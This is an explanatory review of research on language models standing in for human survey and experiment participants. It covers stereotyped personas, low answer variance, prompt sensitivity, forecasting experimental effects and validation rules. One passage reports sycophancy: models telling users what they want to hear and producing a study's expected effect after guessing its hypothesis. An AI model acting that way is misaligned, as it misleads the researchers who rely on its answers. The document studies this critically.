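Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, would expect stereotypes because of how developers train the models. People seldom state their race or disability when they write online, and text that mentions "a blind person" is often about blind people rather than by them. A persona prompt that names a group can therefore produce outsiders' views of that group.

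To test this, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States across 16 identities. Some answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then measured whether four models' persona responses were closer to the first set of answers or the second. The models included the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

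The researchers used six measures of similarity on four models, giving 24 comparisons per identity. When the models were asked what it is like to be a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border, which most blind people probably would not consider relevant.

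The effect was weaker on political questions, where White personas showed it in only 15 of 48 comparisons, and it disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. So personas don't always produce outsiders' views, and the groups most affected aren't always marginalized ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that outsiders are more likely than White people to mention that someone is White. They also found that giving a persona a name common among Black Americans, instead of the label "Black", usually moved the answers closer to what Black participants had written.

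### What a detailed persona adds

A comparison with European survey data shows that some models use little of the persona they are given. Chuyao Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated 685 respondents in each of 30 countries on 42 questions from the European Social Survey. For each question, Wang correlated the 30 countries' real averages with their simulated averages.

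When the persona included only a respondent's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation between simulated and real answers was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, but further details about work, income, politics and family did not consistently improve it. Within countries, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to those of the real people the personas were based on, with a median correlation of no more than 0.03. A simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21.

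Chuyao Wang also predicted each country's averages from those of its neighbors, without a language model. These predictions ranked the countries about as well as the model's did and were much closer to the actual averages, with a typical error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the model. The two models were small open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might use the details better.

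Language models do use the facts in a persona, but they overuse them. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini on 14,000 respondents from 28 countries in the same survey. The personas included people's personal values and demographic facts. The simulated answers correlated with those of the matching individuals at .28 for Gemini and .26 for GPT-5-mini. Perfect use of the same facts would give a correlation of about .44, because the facts explain only 19% of the variance in people's answers.

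Differences between personas produced variance equal to 62% of total human variance in Gemini's answers and 47% in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Two religious, conservative Polish women of the same age often disagree, but their simulated counterparts seldom do. Gemini's total variance works out to nearly 90% of the human total, so a researcher who checked only the overall spread would find little wrong. But most of Gemini's variation was between different kinds of people, whereas most human variation is among people with the same profile. A study that used these answers to compare religious and secular Europeans would tend to exaggerate how predictable their opinions are. Running each persona repeatedly restored only 12% of the missing individual variation.

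### When sensitivity to wording is a fault

Abdurahman and colleagues found that adding a study introduction to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's scores for extraversion (d = 0.54), openness (0.30) and agreeableness (0.14). GPT-3.5's small standard deviation inflates these effect sizes too. For example, if its standard deviation were one-fifth of the human one (a hypothetical figure), a d of 0.54 would be a shift of about 0.11 human standard deviations.

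Abdurahman and colleagues took their prompt changes from research showing that such details also affect people's answers, so a perfect simulation would react to the introduction in the same direction and by the same amount as people do. They compared GPT-3.5 with itself, not with people who had read the same introduction, so they couldn't tell whether its reaction was unrealistic. Reacting to changes that don't affect people is a fault, as when GPT-3.5 switched from strongly conservative to strongly liberal because the options were in reverse order, but so is failing to react to changes that do.

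A prompt's tone can greatly affect a model's answers. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave twelve models ten questions about values and placed their answers on a map that researchers use to compare national cultures. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, but another by only 0.11. All ten models that answered enough questions, including Chinese ones, landed in the half of the map associated with self-expression, where Western countries cluster. The Western lean therefore persisted, but a model's exact position was unreliable.

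Nguyen and Ahmad also report that noise exceeded signal in 42% of the combinations of model and question. They define noise as the variation across wordings and repeated runs, and signal as the spread between models. If all twelve models gave nearly the same Western answer, that spread would be small and noise would exceed it. The 42% is therefore a reason to distrust rankings of models by culture, but it is little evidence about whether the models lean Western as a group.

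Some failures are partly due to how the researcher words the prompt. In Chuyao Wang's study, the model received most answer scales as bare numbers, while the human respondents had seen labeled cards. When asked whether gay people should be free to live as they wish, where a low number means agreement, the model ranked the countries almost backwards (a correlation of −0.82). Across such questions, labeling both ends of the scale in words largely removed the reversal.

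### Changes of wording that change the meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Sarah Schröder and four colleagues looked for wording changes that people notice but models miss. They took 30 of the moral scenarios that Dillion and colleagues used and altered a few words, or even one letter, to change the meaning. In one, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" instead did it "to shave him". They collected ratings from four models, including CENTAUR, which was built to reproduce human behavior, and from 374 Americans, each of whom saw either the original or the altered versions.

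On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at .97 or more. On the altered ones, the correlations fell to between .46 and .64:

| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, altered | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
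| CENTAUR | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

The ratings ran from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). People gave 2.60 to someone campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and −1.35 when the prisoners were "rightfully" convicted. GPT-4o-mini gave the two versions 3.86 and 3.81.

CENTAUR did no better than Llama 3.1, the model its developers started from, so training on millions of human answers didn't help here. The evidence against these two models is weaker than against the GPT models. Both rated the original and altered scenarios more similarly than people did, but this difference from people was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a separate test, however, a single regression line could not adequately describe both people's ratings and either model's.

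Several altered scenarios are bizarre, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and people disagreed about them more than about the originals. A human average near zero may therefore partly reflect confusion, but the answer about the prisoners is a simple misreading. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, since all four models tested date from 2024 or earlier, or derive from one that does. But the experiment still undermines the .95 correlation as evidence that GPT-3.5 would judge a new scenario as people do. Its correlation with human judgments was just as high on familiar scenarios, then fell sharply when their meaning changed.

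### Choosing the settings

Researchers who make a silicon sample must choose a model, a temperature, the details in each persona and the format of the questions. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate*, used 252 combinations of such choices to simulate the same 85 people. These people had answered one questionnaire on whether people generally get what they deserve and another on their gut feelings toward Black and White Americans. Their scores on the two questionnaires correlated at .26. In the silicon samples, the correlation ranged from −.40 to .78. One GPT-3.5 setup produced a correlation of .24 at a temperature of 1, .00 at 0.5 and −.18 at 1.5. Setups that did well by one criterion, such as ranking the participants, often did badly by another.

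With only 85 participants, however, the human data are unreliable too. When Cummins repeatedly split the participants into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by .24. The silicon samples' correlations typically differed from the human ones by .26, which is only slightly worse. But the setups that most often came closer than the human halves used few or no demographic details, so their success didn't come from simulating those particular people.

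Cummins then reran Argyle and colleagues' mock interview, in which the model fills in one survey answer from a person's other answers, with 500 of the original respondents and 66 setups, 53 of which produced enough usable answers. Cummins measured how closely the associations between answers matched those in the human data. GPT-3's original answers scored .72, and the new setups ranged from .23 to .84, with a median of .58. Some of that range is unsurprising, because half of the setups left out party, ideology and other political details. But five of the ten best setups were among those with less information, and the best used GPT-3.5 rather than the newer GPT-5-mini.

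A researcher who tried all 66 setups and published only the best could make silicon sampling look excellent. Researchers can check for this with human data. Cummins chose the best setup using half of the respondents and tested it on the other half, and its score fell only from .88 to .80. The same procedure failed with the 85 participants of the earlier study, where the chosen setup missed the human correlation by .003 in the first half and by .38 in the second.

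## When a simulation can count as evidence about people

The best evidence so far in favor of simulated participants comes from a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues, who compared simulated answers with human ones on a far larger scale than Cummins did. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to see different material, such as a persuasive message, and calculated the treatment effect, which is the difference between two groups' average answers. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a variety of Americans who had seen the same material, then calculated the effects from its answers.

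In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the same work, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found a correlation of .85 between GPT-4's predictions and the real effects, which made it at least as accurate as human forecasters. To check whether GPT-4 was remembering published results, they also looked at studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in its training data. The correlation for those studies was .90. The *Nature* version also found high correlations for studies that had not been published or posted before the training data ended.

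This check rules out the possibility that GPT-4 had memorized the results. It doesn't show that GPT-4 would do as well on an experiment unlike any in its training data, since a new message about vaccines may work much as older ones did. Lehr (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data.

GPT-4 was also much better at forecasting results than GPT-3.5, the model that Abdurahman and colleagues had criticized. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was .89 for GPT-4's forecasts, .87 for those of 119 human experts and .07 for GPT-3.5's.

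GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large an effect would be. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the *Nature* paper that GPT-4's estimates were around twice the real effects, an error that doesn't lower the correlation. If a psychologist planned a study around a predicted effect of 0.4 standard deviations but the real effect was 0.2, they would recruit about 100 people per group instead of nearly 400. The study would then have about a 29% chance of detecting the effect instead of the usual 80%.

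### Why the average effect is easier to predict

These results are compatible with the finding that models' answers vary far too little. Write the model's average answer in each group as the human average plus an error, b₁ with the message and b₀ without it. The effect that the model predicts is then

predicted effect = real effect + (b₁ − b₀).

An error that is the same in both groups of an experiment cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. Suppose people's support for a policy averages 3.9 on a seven-point scale without a message and 4.1 with it, and a model always answers 5.0 without the message and 5.2 with it. The model overstates support by 1.1 points and its answers don't vary within either group, but its predicted effect of 0.2 is exactly right. It would still be useless for an opinion poll, which measures the level of support. Smith (2026), in *How well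 synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a study for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

An average effect can also hide what a psychologist wants to know. If a message raises support by a point among half of the population and lowers it by a point among the other half, the average effect is zero, so a model that predicts no reaction from anyone still gets the average right. Models seem to do worse at reproducing interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

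The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes measuring something that exists from forecasting something that hasn't happened yet. Nobody has to talk to voters to forecast an election. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 can forecast experimental results well without resembling the participants, provided that people keep running experiments to check its forecasts against.

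### The case for social simulations

*Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) came out before the *Nature* paper and used its earlier version as the leading evidence. Jacy Anthis and his co-authors think that simulations are good enough for pilot and exploratory studies and could soon be useful for more. They write that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects after an adjustment for measurement error. Without that adjustment, a correlation of .85 corresponds to only 72%. They also cite a project that interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulation of each one. That is a promising way to get more out of human data, but it still requires human participants.

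Anthis accepts much of the criticism. Stanford University (2025) reported his view that models often give biased, sycophantic or insufficiently varied answers and generalize poorly to new settings. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, is a particular problem in experiments because a model that guesses the hypothesis may produce the expected effect. This could be one reason GPT-4's effects were too large.

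In July 2025, Anthis also thought that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements. GPT-5.4, released the following March, still produced only about a quarter of the human spread in Lam and colleagues' test. But Lam and colleagues used ordinary persona prompts, so their result is weak evidence about the specialized methods that Anthis wants researchers to develop.

### Rules for using simulated people

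A year after his critique, Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research*, advised researchers on how to use language models and reviewers on how to judge the results. For simulated participants, they first require evidence that the model behaves as people do in the specific context of the study, ideally from giving people some of the same tasks. Success on a different task isn't enough, as the study with reworded moral scenarios showed. In a revised version of that study, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) likewise advise checking the model for each specific experiment.

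This removes only some of the savings. A researcher with 200 similar scenarios could test 40 on people and, if the model's responses matched theirs well, simulate the other 160. The 40 should be chosen at random, since otherwise the researcher could pick ones on which the model happens to agree with people.

The primer also makes an exception for studies that would be unethical or impractical with people. Researchers must then show that the model has the capabilities and cognitive processes that the human behavior requires, or constrain its output to fit established patterns of human behavior. The second option doesn't help researchers test a theory, because output they have forced to agree with a theory is not evidence for it.

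Researchers should also keep their test items out of the training data. A model trained on a questionnaire, its published results and people's opinions about them can give humanlike answers by repeating that material. Abdurahman and colleagues extend the concern to popular theories of human behavior and to norms about how people ought to behave. They suggest writing new items or using "unlearning" methods, which try to remove the influence of particular material from a model. New items are easier to write than new theories, so this rule is hard to follow for topics people have discussed for centuries.

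Another rule is to avoid treating a thousand runs of one model as a thousand independent people. All of the runs share whatever mistakes the model makes. If τ is the typical size of that shared error and σ is the standard deviation between runs, the uncertainty of an average over n runs is

√(τ² + σ²/n).

With σ = 1 and n = 1,000, the second part contributes only about 0.03. If τ is 0.3, the total is still 0.30, and a million more runs would barely change it. A statistical test that leaves out τ will therefore find almost any difference significant. The primer recommends hierarchical models, which are statistical models that account for groups of related observations. But these can't estimate τ from a single language model, because an error common to every run looks the same as a real finding. Researchers need several language models or some human answers to detect such an error.

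The remaining rules are meant to let others repeat the work. Researchers should publish their exact prompts because small changes to a prompt can change the results. In one study that Abdurahman and colleagues cite, changing only the punctuation and layout of an answer template lowered a model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. Researchers should also record the exact model version and the date because companies change models while keeping the same name. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the average length of its answers fell from 638 characters to about four.

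Once a company withdraws a model, researchers can't rerun a study on it, even if they know its exact name and date. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* used Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic retired after the study was submitted, so the researchers had to run a later test on Claude Haiku 4.5. The primer therefore favors models that anyone can download and keep, but it accepts a company's private model if researchers can justify using it, for example because it performs better.

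### Correcting the simulation with human answers

These rules don't specify how closely simulated answers must match human ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, compare two approaches to drawing valid conclusions about cause and effect. The first is to improve the model or the prompt until the simulated answers seem interchangeable with people's. They consider this useful for exploration, but it offers no statistical guarantee for studies meant to confirm a hypothesis. The second is to collect some human answers and use them to correct the simulated ones. Under stated assumptions, this gives valid estimates even if the model is wrong.

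In a simple version, a researcher simulates 10,000 people and gets an average of 4.5. The researcher also questions a random sample of 200 real people, who average 3.8, and finds that the model predicted an average of 4.4 for them. The model was too high by 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4.5 − 0.6 = 3.9. This correction works even if the model is inaccurate, as long as the 200 are a random sample of the population in question. However, a poor model makes the estimate little more precise than one based on the 200 answers alone.

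The gain in precision depends on r, the correlation between the model's predictions and individual people's answers. With unlimited simulated people and the best weighting, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − r². The correlation of .28 that Suchecki and Florès found for Gemini 2.5 Flash would reduce the variance by 8%, making a survey of 1,000 people as precise as one of about 1,085. Doubling the effective sample size requires a correlation of about .71. An ordinary regression on the facts in the personas would reduce the variance more than Gemini's predictions would.

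van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, apply this approach to randomized experiments. Their software helps researchers decide how much of a budget to spend on people and how much on predictions. At correlations like Gemini's, most of the money should probably still go to people, unless they are very expensive to recruit.

### Predicting without understanding

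In their 2024 critique, Abdurahman and his co-authors also repeat a warning from Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett that scientists who rely on AI may develop "illusions of understanding", believing that they have explained something when they have only obtained a plausible output. Greater accuracy does not remove this risk. Even if GPT-4 correctly predicts that one message will persuade more people than another, a psychologist still has to find out why. The same is true of any statistical forecast, but a language model will also write a fluent explanation on request, which may have nothing to do with how it made the prediction.

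Messeri and Crockett also warn of scientific monocultures, in which many researchers rely on the same tools and stop asking questions those tools can't handle. Language models do best on short texts about familiar topics. If simulated studies of such texts are quick and cheap to publish, researchers may do more of them and fewer studies of children, physical behavior or remote communities. A mistake in one popular model could then affect hundreds of papers.

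The evidence for this prediction about researchers is still indirect. In the primer, Abdurahman and colleagues point to an experiment in which working with a language model made individuals more creative but their output as a group more alike. Psychologists could respond differently, such as by spending the money they save on harder studies.

### Abdurahman's simulated town

In December 2025, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues published *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, a simulation study on a topic that fits the primer's exception. They wanted to know whether groups are led into conflict by realistic threats (to people's safety or resources) or symbolic threats (to their values or traditions). Real groups often face both at once, which makes their effects hard to separate, and researchers can't ethically put people in danger to find out.

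The researchers built a virtual town with 25 characters, called agents. A language model wrote each agent's plans, actions and conversations over three simulated days. The agents had individual personas but belonged to one of two groups with no history or culture, so that stereotypes about real groups would not affect the results. The researchers switched each threat on or off separately, creating four conditions, by repeatedly inserting statements into the text that guided an agent's perception and memory. An agent might receive the statement that it strongly felt physically threatened by Group B, or that it strongly felt its traditions were threatened.

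Realistic threat increased hostile actions more than symbolic threat did, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16 on a logarithmic scale. If the researchers coded each threat as 0 when absent and 1 when present, realistic threat alone raised the rate of hostile actions by 39% and symbolic threat alone by 17%. Together they raised it by about 40%, because an interaction of −0.15 canceled nearly all of the symbolic effect. Symbolic threat worked mostly by making agents favor their own group. Friendly or neutral contact between the groups, which the researchers had not programmed, predicted less hostility in the following hour.

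They also recorded the model's internal activity as it processed short descriptions of threatening and harmless situations, and treated the average difference between the two as its representation of threat. They found a representation of hostility in a similar way, and when they artificially strengthened it, the rated hostility of the model's responses rose from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. This shows that their statements activated the intended concepts and that such internal activity affects what the model writes.

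In the internal results, though, symbolic threat had the larger effect, the opposite of the ranking in the paper's title. Compared with statements denying any threat, symbolic statements moved the model's activity further toward hostility than realistic ones did (d = 6.38 against 3.89). Artificially inducing symbolic threat also raised hostility slightly more (0.78 against 0.55). Abdurahman and colleagues caution that this kind of intervention can blur the details of a situation, so the behavior in the town may still be the better measure.

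### The town by the primer's rules

The study does well on openness. The researchers shared their code and materials and used models from the French company Mistral, whose downloadable models the primer recommends. They sensibly chose Mistral because models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility. But this also means that the amount of hostility in the town depends on how a company trained its model, so the 39% should not be read as an estimate for people.

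The study only partly addresses whether its observations are independent. The main analysis used 37,105 hourly observations and accounted for many of them coming from the same agent. The result was nearly the same when the researchers added up hostility across the whole town, and it held across different random starting points. None of these checks addresses an error that all the agents share because the same model writes them. Repeating the simulation with an unrelated model would be a better test than adding more days or agents.

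The human comparison is the weakest part. Abdurahman and colleagues found that simulated employers discriminated between job applicants by appearance and origin in patterns similar to those in research on human hiring. This is some reason to think the agents reproduce human bias, but it doesn't concern threat or violence. It may not be independent evidence about bias either, since a model's training data could include descriptions of hiring discrimination. Their finding on contact also agrees with earlier human research, but that research could be in the training data too. They describe comparing a simulation with matching data from a real conflict as a "natural next step" for the main result.

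They might appeal to the primer's exception, since nobody could ethically run this experiment on people. But the exception requires that a threat lead to hostility in the model by the same process as in a person, and the internal measurements show only that the model distinguishes realistic from symbolic threat. Researchers could also make milder comparisons with people, by asking them how they would respond to the situations the agents faced or by checking whether smaller threats in laboratory experiments produce the same ranking.

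The model could well be repeating what people have written about threats. The researchers took the distinction from Integrated Threat Theory, which is published, and political scientists have long argued over whether material or symbolic grievances cause wars. Giving the groups neutral names keeps out stereotypes about particular nations or races, but not the common belief that people fight when they feel physically unsafe. Abdurahman and colleagues describe the human evidence on which threat dominates as mixed, so the model had no agreed answer to copy, but it could still have absorbed the more popular one. Researchers could check this by asking the same model, outside the simulated town, which threat makes people more hostile. If it gave the same ranking and the same interaction, the three simulated days would have added little to the answer it gave without them.

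This is consistent with Abdurahman's 2024 critique, which opposed replacing people but accepted simulation as a supplement if researchers validated it. The 2025 paper likewise calls simulations "complements rather than replacements for human data", and acknowledges that the model probably has WEIRD biases and limited diversity of thought. The researchers therefore limit their findings to conflict within the cultures that the model reflects. But even this narrower claim depends on the model behaving as Western people do when they feel threatened, which the hiring comparison can't establish.

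The paper's conclusions also go further than its label of "complement" suggests. Abdurahman and colleagues recommend that real-world efforts to reduce conflict focus on making people feel materially secure. They base this advice about people mainly on simulated agents, whose response to threat they had not yet compared with people's. By the standards of the critique and the primer, the simulation is a good source of hypotheses about conflict, including its ranking of the two threats, which still needs to be tested with human participants.
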